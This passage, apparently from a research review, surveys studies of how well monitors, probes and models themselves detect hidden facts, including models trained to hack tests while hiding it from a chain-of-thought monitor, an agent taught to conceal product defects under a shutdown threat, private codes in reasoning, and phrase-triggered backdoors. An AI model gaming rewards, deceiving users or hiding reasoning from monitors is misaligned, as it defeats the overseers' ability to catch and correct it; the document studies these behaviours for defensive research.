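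*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the final vector from that of the output matrix by decoding the same vector with matrices from different points in training. Given "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of the model Pythia-1B scored the incorrect "is" above "are". With the output matrix from the end of training, the same vector gave "are". An example with two-number vectors shows how this can happen. If the final vector is (2, 1) and the matrix's row for "are" minus its row for "is" is (−1, 1), "are" scores 1 lower than "is". If later training changes that difference to (1, 1), "are" scores 3 higher for the same vector.

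Early in training, linear probes could recover whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's output matrix reliably favoured the right verb. He and colleagues then pretrained small models that differed in how fast the output matrix learned. When the matrix learned faster, the gap closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss, so the gap depends at least partly on the matrix. However, they trained each small model only once, and a gap early in training doesn't show that a finished model loses signals at the same step.

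For finished models, Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the residual stream with the logits. They showed three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, a picture and asked whether it contained a certain object, with a one-word reply. They then trained probes to recover facts that the reply didn't need, such as the object's size or the number of other objects. Their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes include the following:

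| What the probe reads | Object's colour (chance 12%) | Object's size (chance 50%) | Average error in the number of other objects (baseline 2.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top two logits ("Yes" and "No") | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Logits for all variants of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 65% | 1.67 |
| Twice as many top logits as the model has layers | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
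| Fifteen times as many top logits as layers | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| The same set, with only the top 20 visible per query | 48% | 67% | 1.55 |

An observer can recover almost nothing about the object's colour from the scores for "Yes" and "No", but can recover it from a larger set of logits as well as from the residual stream. Most of this information must therefore lie in the scores of tokens that the model is very unlikely to choose. The information reaches the logits but is lost in a one-word answer. An observer limited to the top 20 logits, as in many commercial interfaces, loses part of the information but can still identify the colour with accuracy well above chance.

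Some of the information that researchers read from inside the network is also available in the final logits. Fedzechkina and colleagues tracked the scores for "Yes" and "No" through every layer with a *tuned lens*, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. Given the same number of values, a probe on the final logits recovered the colour 85% of the time, compared with 62% for a linear probe on the tuned-lens scores. The tuned lens was slightly better for counting the other objects.

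The researchers also blurred the pictures or added noise, which often changed a "yes" answer to "no". From the top two logits, probes identified the type of corruption 37% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers write that these logits predict the corruption with high accuracy, but their results look much weaker than that.

They treated the generated word as a single bit and did not run a probe on it, so the comparison stops at the logits. The targets were also facts about the picture, which anyone with the picture could check. A hidden fact about the model's own behavior might be easier or harder to recover.

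### Asking the model

The last stage is a report in the model's own words. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (OWMI), Ferrara (2026) compared such reports with the activations. Ferrara ran the model unaltered on a question from an existing benchmark, then ran it again with one internal component set to zero, rescaled, made noisy or replaced. The component could be a site in the residual stream, an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text) or a single feature. Ferrara then asked the model whether its computation had changed, how sure it was, where the change occurred, what kind of change it was and what the change removed.

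OWMI's controls include *sham* trials, in which the model gets the same questions with nothing altered, and trials with a random perturbation meant to disturb the output as much as the targeted change does. Ferrara achieved this match for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral 7B, the random perturbation disturbed the output about 40% more than the targeted change did. For the other six models, it had a standard size regardless of its effect.

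The framework also requires outside observers that see only the visible text. Ferrara planned three: an unaltered copy of the same model, a stronger open-weight model, and a classifier trained on visible outputs. A report would have to beat the best of the three to count as introspection. The main experiments used only the unaltered copy. A small pilot included the other two, but it tested the classifier on 13 cases and gave the stronger model no sham trials for comparison.

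In the test of all eight models, the questions about the alteration came before the model had answered the benchmark question, so the observer had only the benchmark question to read. This doesn't change the finding that the models' reports did no better than the sham trials. But it means the test doesn't show whether an outsider could have detected the alteration from what the altered model wrote.

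Ferrara ran the most trials on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, the models' reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, and their advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points according to a statistical test. In the smaller test of all eight models, all of Qwen's readable reports were that nothing had changed, whether or not something had. Mistral reported a change in 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of sham trials.

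That tight bound applies only to these two models. The eight-model test had 508 usable pairs in total, with AUROCs from 0.417 to 0.527, so it could have missed a modest ability in one of the other six. Ferrara also moved the alteration to attention heads, features and other layers in three models, whose reports had an AUROC of 0.5036 over 1,113 pairs.

In those further tests, the software could not read the reply in 14.4% of the altered trials and 11.1% of the sham trials. Ferrara left these trials out of the main score. An outsider who flagged every unreadable reply as altered would reach an AUROC of about 0.52, which is poor but better than the models' own reports.

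Phi-4 claimed a change in 58.0% of trials with a random perturbation, but in only 29.5% of trials with a targeted one, which is close to its sham rate. Ferrara interprets the higher rate as a response to general disturbance. So changes in phi-4's activations can affect its reports, even though the targeted changes didn't.

### What the probe adds

To check whether there was anything to report, Ferrara trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. At layer 16, the site of the alteration, the probes told altered trials from sham trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. In the later layers that Ferrara tested, including Mistral's last, they made no errors on 48 test cases. (That is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.)

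Ferrara concludes that the activations hold the information and that it fails to reach the verbal report. A trained probe did succeed where the model's own answers failed, but this doesn't show that the model had the information in a form it could use. The probe learned from 144 labelled examples what this kind of alteration looks like. The model had no such examples, so it may have been unable to interpret the signal in its own activations.

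The probe also read an average over all positions in the prompt, but the first token of the reply depends only on the final vector at the last position, where the signal may have been weak or missing. To show that the model uses a signal, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the report changes, as Macar and colleagues did with the gates.

The experiment also doesn't locate the loss precisely. Ferrara's models always wrote the most likely token, so anyone reading their verdicts is in the position of the observer in the opening example. A shift from 0.40 to 0.45 in the probability of reporting a change would not have altered the verdict, and neither would the shift from 0.2% to 0.3% in Qwen2.5-Coder. Reading the logits might show that some of the signal reaches them.

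Qwen2.5-7B always said that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.86 in sham trials and 0.62 in altered ones. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647, so an observer who read both the verdict and the confidence could tell them apart better than one who read only the verdict.

This result needs replication. It was the largest of eight estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it. The 190 reports behind it came from only 24 benchmark questions, but the statistical interval treats them as independent, so it is probably too narrow. Altering the computation may also make a model less sure of everything, in which case the lower confidence would be a side effect of the alteration rather than a report of it.

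### Training a model to report

Training should help if the difficulty is that a model has never learned to connect these internal changes with words. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered and 400 sham examples, then tested it on 100 of each, using random directions that were not in the training data. The model classified all 200 correctly, so OWMI can detect a report when there is one, and the negative results are not simply due to an insensitive test. But every alteration in this training replaced activations at layer 16 for the first three tokens of the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model would report a different kind of change.

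A much smaller adjustment also worked in Gemma. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations on every run, whether or not they injected a concept. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false positives. They also cite Fonseca Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false positives. The fine-tuning also made those models less likely to refuse requests.

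It is unclear whether such training gives a model a new ability or releases one it already had. Macar and colleagues favour the view that their vector released an existing ability, because the model still depended on the same layers and the vector helped even with injections made after the point where the vector acts. Ferrara's fine-tuning could have built a new detector, much as training a probe does, because it adjusted weights throughout the network on hundreds of labelled examples.

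### Signals that training removes

A signal can also disappear from the activations themselves. Carmichael (2026) studied an internal signal of a model's own errors in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*. When a model gives a wrong token a high probability, its output looks confident, but a probe on its middle layers may still detect signs of the error.

Such a probe is useful only if it adds to what the output already reveals. Carmichael therefore tested how well it predicted the model's *loss* on each token, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the probe's correlation with loss fell from 0.55 to 0.28 after correcting for the model's confidence and the size of its activation vector. Across 13 models, this correction removed 57.7% of the correlation on average. Much of what an error probe finds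 is therefore already visible in the output probabilities.

The remaining signal varied greatly between models in the Pythia family, which share a training recipe. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer had a corrected correlation of about 0.10, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. Six other configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the largest of the three affected models had 3.5 times as many parameters as the smallest. Neither nonlinear probes nor probes at other layers raised the signal to the normal range.

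Carmichael also tracked two Pythia models during training. Their activation vectors were the same length, and both models had the signal at the earliest checkpoint he measured. The model with 24 layers and 16 heads then lost the signal while its predictions kept improving.

The paper's title claims more than this. The signal survives in Mistral 7B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, although their architectures are broadly similar, which suggests that the training recipe matters too. Carmichael makes the same point in the paper and describes the evidence from outside Pythia as observational. Within Pythia, three runs that share both layer count and head count can't show which of the two is responsible.

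A low score doesn't necessarily mean that errors have become harder to detect, either. The measure counts only what the model's confidence doesn't show, so it would also fall if the model learned to express the signal in its confidence, where an outside observer could still see it.

The signal has some practical value where it survives. Carmichael trained probes on Wikipedia text and applied them unchanged to question-answering tasks, flagging the most suspicious 20% of cases. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the probe caught errors that confidence missed, amounting to 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors. Developers who want this extra protection would have to check for the signal before choosing a model, since a better probe may not be able to restore it afterwards.

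## What is the most that any observer could recover?

A monitor may miss something because it is weak or because the text does not contain the information. One way to tell which is to work out how well a perfect monitor could do with the same text. Anwar and colleagues define such a monitor and derive a limit on how much it can gain from reading a model's reasoning.

The setup has four variables: X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output, and Y is the property to detect, such as whether code games its tests. The model generates Z from X, then O from both. Y depends only on X and O. The perfect monitor is given X and Z but not O. It is also given the exact probability that the model produces each output from that prompt and chain, and the exact probability that each output has the property. From these it computes how likely each possible verdict is to be correct and reports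 the most likely one.

### The bound

For some prompts, a monitor can be accurate from the prompt alone. If a model games the tests on 80% of its attempts at a task, a monitor that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time without reading the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues therefore look at the gain, δ, which is the accuracy of the perfect monitor minus the accuracy of an equally perfect monitor that sees only the prompt.

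Given a prompt x and chain z, the perfect monitor is right with probability equal to the largest value of p(y | x, z). If it sees only the prompt, that probability is the largest value of p(y | x). These two maxima differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between p(y | x, z) and p(y | x) over all values of Y. For example, if the chain moves "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 and "no" from 0.5 to 0.4, the sum is 0.2.

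The next step uses a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. It limits the summed difference to √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The last step is to average over all prompts and chains. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, and the average of D is by definition the mutual information between the property and the chain, given the prompt. This gives

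δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)).

The information is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the chain of thought carries 0.02 nats about the property, reading it can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most √0.04, or 0.2. A monitor that was right 70% of the time from the prompt alone could then be right at most 90% of the time.

The bound can be tightened because the two maxima differ by at most half of the summed difference. In the example, the best guess improves by 0.1, which is half of the summed difference of 0.2. The same argument then gives a limit of √(I/2), which is 0.1 for 0.02 nats. This limit is nearly attainable, since a chain that moves even odds to 60:40 in one direction or the other carries 0.0201 nats and raises accuracy from 50% to 60%.

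Anwar and colleagues also ask how much information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, 70% accuracy takes at least 0.119 bits, 90% takes at least 0.531 and 99% takes at least 0.919. Going from 90% to 99% takes more than three times as much additional information as going from 50% to 70%.

Information doesn't guarantee a gain, though, partly because δ measures accuracy. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs, and its chain mentions the test file in all of those runs and in another 15% of runs where it doesn't cheat. The chain then carries 0.157 nats about cheating, so the bound allows a gain of up to 0.56, but the actual gain is zero. Even when the chain mentions the test file, the chance that the model cheated is only 40%, so the perfect monitor always answers "not cheating" and is right 90% of the time, as it would be without the chain. A developer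 who inspected the runs that mention the test file would still find every cheat.

### Predicting the output but not the property

The bound involves information about one property. Developers often don't know in advance which property will matter, so it would be convenient if a chain that was informative about the output were informative about everything else. Anwar and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. The information that a chain carries about the output splits into two parts:

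I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The information a chain of thought carries about the output is the sum of two parts, one about the property and one about whatever else varies in the output. Neither part can be negative, so if the chain carries no information about the output, it carries none about the property, and reading it can't help. If the chain does carry information about the output, all of it may be about things other than the property.

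Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four programs. The program either solves the problem or hard-codes the test answers, and its comments are in either English or French. The chain of thought always reveals the language of the comments and nothing else. This narrows four possible outputs to two, so the chain of thought carries one bit of information about the output, but even a perfect monitor reading it could only guess whether the model cheated.

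Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require the models to reason in writing. If a model needs its chain to get the answer, the chain must be informative about the output, so it meets the necessary condition. The model might still leave out what a monitor is looking for. A chain can also meet the condition without being needed, for example if the model made it up to justify an answer it had already settled on.

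The condition is only necessary when the property depends on the output. Suppose, in the professor's hint example, that the model always answers D. In half of the runs it follows the professor and says so in its chain, and in the other half it works the problem out there and arrives at D anyway. Because the output never varies, the chain carries no information about it, but the chain still shows in every run whether the hint swayed the model. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their causal model may not apply to properties of the computation or of the model itself. This caveat covers many of the properties monitors look for, including most of those in introspection research.

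For properties that do depend on the output, a perfect monitor that sees the output is never worse than one that sees only the reasoning. Its advantage is at most √(2 I(Y;O|X,Z)), so it's large only if the reasoning leaves details of the output undecided and the property depends on those details. For example, the reasoning might describe a correct recursive algorithm without specifying whether the code passes a large matrix by value, which could make the program run out of memory. Anwar and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for a monitor that also reads activations. That bound depends on how much information about the property the activations add to the text.

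The order can reverse with real monitors, because the chain of thought may hold more usable information. A plan to cheat can be obvious in the reasoning but hard to spot in 300 lines of code.

### How a real monitor falls short

A real monitor has to estimate which outputs are likely to follow from the chain and which outputs have the property, while the perfect monitor knows both. Anwar and colleagues call the error in the first estimate the *information gap* and the error in the second the *elicitation error*. Both are average KL divergences between the truth and the monitor's estimate. If they add up to ε, the real monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the perfect monitor's. For example, if each error is 0.01 nats, accuracy is at most 0.2 lower.

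If a chain of thought is in a cipher that the monitor can't read, the monitor has a large information gap. If the monitor correctly predicts the code but doesn't realise that the code games the tests, that is elicitation error. The jury of OpenAI models that accepted a false claim about null characters could see the final answer, so that was elicitation error too.

A developer can reduce the information gap by choosing a monitor that resembles the monitored model, or by training the monitor on examples of that model's chains of thought and outputs. Elicitation error can be reduced with a more capable monitor, more computation per verdict or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate at present, because current models are poor at hiding their reasoning in a code. They cite cases in which misleading rationalisations distracted monitors or text planted in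 the transcript hijacked them.

The split is less useful for diagnosing a particular failure. A language model prompted for a verdict doesn't carry out the two steps separately, so there's no obvious way to measure each error. The information gap also counts mistakes that don't affect the verdict. In the example of the four programs, a monitor that couldn't predict the language of the comments would have a large information gap, but its verdicts on cheating would be no worse.

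### Using the model to predict itself

Suppose a model has learned a private code in which "check the edge cases" means "hard-code the answers". An outside monitor would read the phrase literally, but the model itself reliably follows it with hard-coded answers. A developer can use this by giving the same model the prompt and the chain of thought, having it write several outputs, and passing each one to a separate judge. The monitor's estimate is the fraction of outputs that the judge flags.

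Anwar and colleagues call this setup *policy-as-monitor*, since "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts. It has no information gap, because the outputs come from the same distribution that a monitor needs to predict. Elicitation error remains, because the judge can still be wrong. Sampling error also remains, though the theory leaves it out. If the model cheats 1% of the time after a given chain, there is about a 90% chance that ten samples will include no cheating.

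Policy-as-monitor resembles letting the model finish and then reading its output, except that nobody has to carry out the action first. The model only has to continue the text as it normally would, so it doesn't need to be honest or to represent the phrase as a code. Asking the model "Are you planning to hard-code the answers?" is different because the question is a new prompt, and the result doesn't guarantee that the model's reply will match what it goes on to do.

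Anwar and colleagues use the result to explain a finding by Stickland and Korbak, who trained a model to write obfuscated reasoning and found that the best monitor for it was the model itself. The explanation is plausible, but the proof applies to a monitor that predicts outputs exactly as the model would produce them, and a copy of the model prompted to give a verdict may not do this.

### When text and activations determine each other

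Control engineers call a system *observable* if an outsider can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It defines the state as the model's context window, the last c tokens of text. Each new token enters the window and pushes out the oldest.

By this definition, a standard language model that chooses its tokens deterministically is observable, because once it has written c tokens, the window contains only text the observer has already seen. An observer who also knows the prompt knows the state from the start. Liu and colleagues accept that this state is only a copy of the data, and suggest that the activations are better described as a "mental state". But the activations are a fixed function of the tokens, so an observer with the model's weights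 can recompute them.

An earlier version of the paper, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), adapted a psychological definition of "feelings" to mean internal histories that the output doesn't reveal. It concluded that current language models can't have feelings in this sense unless someone hides part of the prompt.

That exception covers most commercial chatbots, which have system prompts that the user can't see. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B one of 100 hidden single-token system prompts, followed by a visible sentence. Even after 100 tokens of output, up to 35% of the hidden prompts had produced identical text in GPT-2, and up to 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. With 1,000 candidate prompts and a visible input optimised to expose the hidden one, the largest group of indistinguishable prompts in GPT-2 fell to about 1% of the candidates.

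The hidden prompt can also be an arbitrary vector, which need not match any word. It took under ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards to construct one that made the model behave normally for a while and then switch to a chosen text. Lindsey's injected concepts similarly change the activations while the visible text stays the same. A user who sees only a summary of the reasoning is also missing part of the state. Observability can fail even without hidden text if a model feeds vectors back to itself instead of tokens, as some proposed designs for reasoning models do.

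A second theorem goes in the opposite direction, from activations to text. According to Bell (2026) in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in standard transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different activations, even when only one residual-stream vector is compared, at the prompt's last token. The proof assumes standard random initial weights and shows that training by gradient descent doesn't cause collisions, in which two prompts produce the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models, and devised an algorithm that reconstructs the prompt from the vector in time proportional to the prompt's length.

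Recovering a prompt from activations requires the activations to be fairly exact. Bell built a different inversion tool, which recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts word for word from clean activations but none after he added a certain kind of random noise. But none of the 1,536 noise settings he tested gave moderate privacy while keeping the activations even moderately useful.

Under the two theorems, an observer with the weights and the complete text can compute every activation, and an observer with the exact activations can recover the prompt. By this standard, no fact about the prompt is lost in the layers, although some facts were much easier than others to recover with the probes in the previous section.

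Neither theorem covers what the activations mean. An observer could reproduce every activation in the run with the professor's hint and still not know whether the hint made the difference. To find out, they might delete the hint and run the model again, or learn which activations carry its influence. Liu and colleagues claim too much when they write that observable models can't serve as Trojan horses. Someone could train a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase. The model's state would be fully observable, but a user who had never typed the phrase would have no warning. Liu and colleagues do note that their own Trojan horses leave the weights untouched.

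### Training for information

If the amount of information in a chain depends on the model that writes it, developers may be able to increase that amount by training the model. Training directly on I(Y;Z|X) requires choosing a property and labelling examples of it. Anwar and colleagues therefore use I(O;Z|X), the information that the chain carries about the output, which requires no labels.

For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains, each followed by an output. The training software then compares each output's probability after its own chain with its average probability after all 16. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio, divided by the output's length and capped. Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.05 after each of the others. Its average is about 0.097, so the logarithm is 2.1. If it has probability 0.8 after every chain, the logarithm is zero, because the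 choice of chain made no difference.

Anwar and colleagues tested this reward in three environments with deliberate loopholes. In the first, the model wrote short Python programs and could see two of the three tests, so it could pass by hard-coding two answers. In the second, it solved hard maths problems, and the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the third, it translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the grader checked only that the result compiled. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, and another Qwen model read the prompt and chain of thought to judge whether the answer was a hack.

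They compared four rewards. One was for the task alone. The second added a bonus when the monitor found no hacking. The last two kept that bonus and added either the information reward or a bonus for chains that led the monitor to the correct verdict, which requires knowing the truth. The following percentages are from the end of training:

| Reward | Python: monitor accuracy | Python: hacking | Maths: monitor accuracy | Maths: hacking | Lean: monitor accuracy | Lean: hacking |
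|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92.5 | 95.7 | 31.9 | 99.1 | 16.0 | 85.1 |
| Task + favourable verdict | 28.5 | 72.0 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 0.8 | 98.4 |
| Task + favourable verdict + information | 88.9 | 11.9 | 94.3 | 1.3 | 51.2 | 25.8 |
| Task + favourable verdict + correct verdict | 94.4 | 5.5 | 94.4 | 0.7 | 80.8 | 6.3 |

Rewarding models for favourable verdicts from the monitor taught them to fool it. Hacking stayed common, and the monitor missed nearly all of it. In one run, the chain of thought described a general method for removing nested items from a list, but the code returned the expected answers to the two visible tests. In the maths and Lean environments, chains of thought became misleading even when the task reward was the only reward, so reasoning can become uninformative without pressure from a monitor.

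The information reward clearly reduced hacking. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that it made hacking easier to detect, because accuracy depends on how common hacking is. With the information reward, a monitor that called every answer genuine would have been right about 88% of the time in the Python environment, 99% in maths and 74% in Lean. The real monitor scored 88.9%, 94.3% and 51.2%, so it beat this trivial rule only in Python, by less than a point.

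The information estimate is also a poor predictor of the monitor's accuracy. In Lean, models trained on the task reward and models trained on the true goal both ended with an estimate of 0.019 nats, but the monitor's accuracy was 16% for the first group and 79% for the second. In maths, some of the estimates were negative, although mutual information can't be. On average, the method gives only a lower bound, which can be far below the true value.

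Another judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the chains for coverage on Emmons and colleagues' scale of 0 to 4. Compared with the task reward alone, the information reward raised coverage from 0.81 to 2.60 in the Python environment and from 0.98 to 2.47 in Lean. However, the maths models that fooled the monitor scored 3.27 for coverage and 3.95 for legibility, so a chain can look complete and readable even when the answer ignores it.

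### Ways to game the information reward

The easiest way to make an output predictable from a chain of thought is to copy the output into it. In Lean, 53% of the chains from models trained with the information reward contained the full final answer, compared with none from models trained on the true goal. When Anwar and colleagues removed the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in any environment, so copying doesn't account for the results. They also told a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, exactly how the reward worked and how to exploit it, and a judge found deliberate gaming in 1.1% of its attempts.

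A private code is a more serious problem because the reward depends on how well the *model* can predict its output from the chain, so a code that only the model can decode gets as much reward as plain English. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while making the monitor predict that it would get them wrong. Without the information reward, the model fooled the monitor almost every time by leaving steps out of its chain, and its accuracy fell to about 60%.

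With the information reward, the results varied from run to run. One model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out its working in full. Three made mistakes in the chain that looked deliberate, then ignored them in the answer. The fifth wrote chains that the monitor couldn't understand. It had the highest information estimate, but it could no longer solve the equations. That run also used a different monitor prompt, which told the monitor not to penalise missing steps. A more capable model might be able to use such a code without losing accuracy. Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring the information with a different language model, so that the monitored model would get no information reward for a code the other model couldn't read.

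### Do the gains carry over to other monitors?

Anwar and colleagues repeated the Python and maths experiments with a Llama model as the monitor and got broadly similar results from the information reward, which shows that the method doesn't depend on one choice of monitor. But because they trained new models against the Llama monitor, the results don't show whether a model trained with one monitor is easier for another to read.

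*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, comes closer to testing that. It uses no monitor, labels or task reward during training, so the model has not been trained against any monitor that later reads it. Training starts from a finished model and focuses on its least informative chains of thought, with no extra reward for the best quarter. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, which should discourage it from inventing a private code.

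In the main test, Anwar and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests. Two language models, GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read part of each chain and predicted whether the response would be safe. A probe made the same prediction from activations. Balanced accuracy rose in all nine combinations of observer and test set, by 3.0 to 10.8 percentage points. On HarmBench, it rose from 60.5% to 70.2% for GPT-4.1-nano and from 71.4% to 80.2% for the probe.

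This is the best evidence here that the gains carry over. A monitor can't raise its balanced accuracy just by guessing the more common verdict. But the models' behaviour also changed, and the remaining unsafe responses may have been easier to spot. Unsafe responses fell from 25.7% to 19.0% on HarmBench and from 31.1% to 22.4% on StrongREJECT, but rose slightly on SORRY-Bench, where all three observers also improved. The paper lists transfer across monitors and instructions as still needing testing.

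They also tried to repair models whose reasoning had already become misleading. One was a Python model that had learned to hide its hacks from a monitor:

| Model | Hacking | Correct programs | Hacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

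They conclude that the version with the penalty gives a more useful monitor, but that depends on how much false alarms matter. The version without the penalty does better on Guan and colleagues' combined score, at 0.44 compared with 0.36. The stronger argument for the penalty is that the model writes more than twice as many correct programs with it. Most of that improvement came from the model writing different chains that already led to correct code before the repair, so the training changed what the model did as well as what it revealed.

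The second case was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that acted as a customer-support agent. It had been given invented documents describing a monitor and the threat of a shutdown, and had learned to hide product defects without showing this in its reasoning. Training with the information reward and the penalty reduced how often it denied defects in the relevant conversations from 55.6% to 24.5%, and raised the share of deceptive cases that the monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%.

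In the third, the researchers had trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. On difficult science questions, its monitorability score, which combines coverage and legibility, had dropped from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of this small loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, which wasn't part of the repair training, it recovered 24% of the loss.

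A reasoning chain can be longer and more readable without affecting the answer. Anwar and colleagues tested for an effect by cutting chains off at different points and measuring whether the next passage changed the probability of the final answer. After training, the share of chains with at least one such passage rose in every comparison, for example from 37.4% to 41.9% for the model with shortened reasoning. The intervals all overlap, so these increases could be due to chance.

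Training a model on a monitor's verdicts doesn't have to encourage deception if the reward is for correct verdicts rather than favourable ones. In the first paper's experiments, that reward reduced hacking more than the information reward did. But it requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour, and it comes from a single monitor. According to Anwar and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded monitor accuracy and found only limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a right-or-wrong signal provides little guidance on how a model should change its reasoning. Neither paper trains one model on correct verdicts and another on information, then tests both with a monitor that is new to both models.

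## Which observers succeed when all read the same text?

If two observers read the same text and only one recovers a hidden fact, the reason must be a difference in what they already know, how closely they resemble the author, or what they do with the text.

The best-studied case is *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue short lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) says the effect was reliable in OpenAI's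 GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud's group found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

Anyone can infer the teacher's preference by comparing the student's answers to questions about animals before and after training. This makes the student an unusual observer, because it doesn't classify the numbers itself.

How the student trains makes a large difference. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students with the same starting weights on the same 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. A student trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) then named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with only 3% for a student that could change all its weights freely. LoRA restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, here of rank one.

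Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning, and concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the effect was stronger at lower ranks. More data also strengthened it, as did other restrictions, such as a penalty on large weight changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student can fit the numbers only in a simple way, and that acquiring a love of cats is one such way.

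The result also depends on how someone questions the student. Nief and colleagues trained a student on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the same system prompt, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in short stories. An auditor who used only an empty system prompt or a one-word question could easily miss the trait.

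Observers that only read the numbers do much worse. Cloud and colleagues found that a language model prompted as a classifier couldn't meaningfully tell two teachers' lists apart. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no trace of the animal in the activations of the parent model, from which teacher and student both start, as it processed the lists. So having the right weights isn't enough if the model only reads the lists.

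However, these comparisons change more than one thing at a time. The student trains on thousands of lists, while a prompted classifier typically sees one or a few. Comparing students with different starting weights is cleaner, because they get the same data and training.

### Does the student need the teacher's weights?

Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between models with different bases. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same for a skill, letter counting. A Qwen model gained 16.8 percentage points after training on a better letter-counter's answers to ordinary instructions. A student from another family, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers.

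Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the things that "the same model" usually lumps together. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families and fine-tuned the teachers to prefer an animal. They counted a run as a success if the student gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did:

| Student compared with teacher | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
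|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
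| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared weights are clearly not necessary, but they help a great deal. The medians understate the gap because they exclude failures, which are far more common when the models differ. Shared initial weights don't explain the whole advantage. They mattered more than data order in Pythia, but OLMo students did slightly better with the same training text than with the same initial weights. The strongest results across different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so they may not carry over to normal practice.

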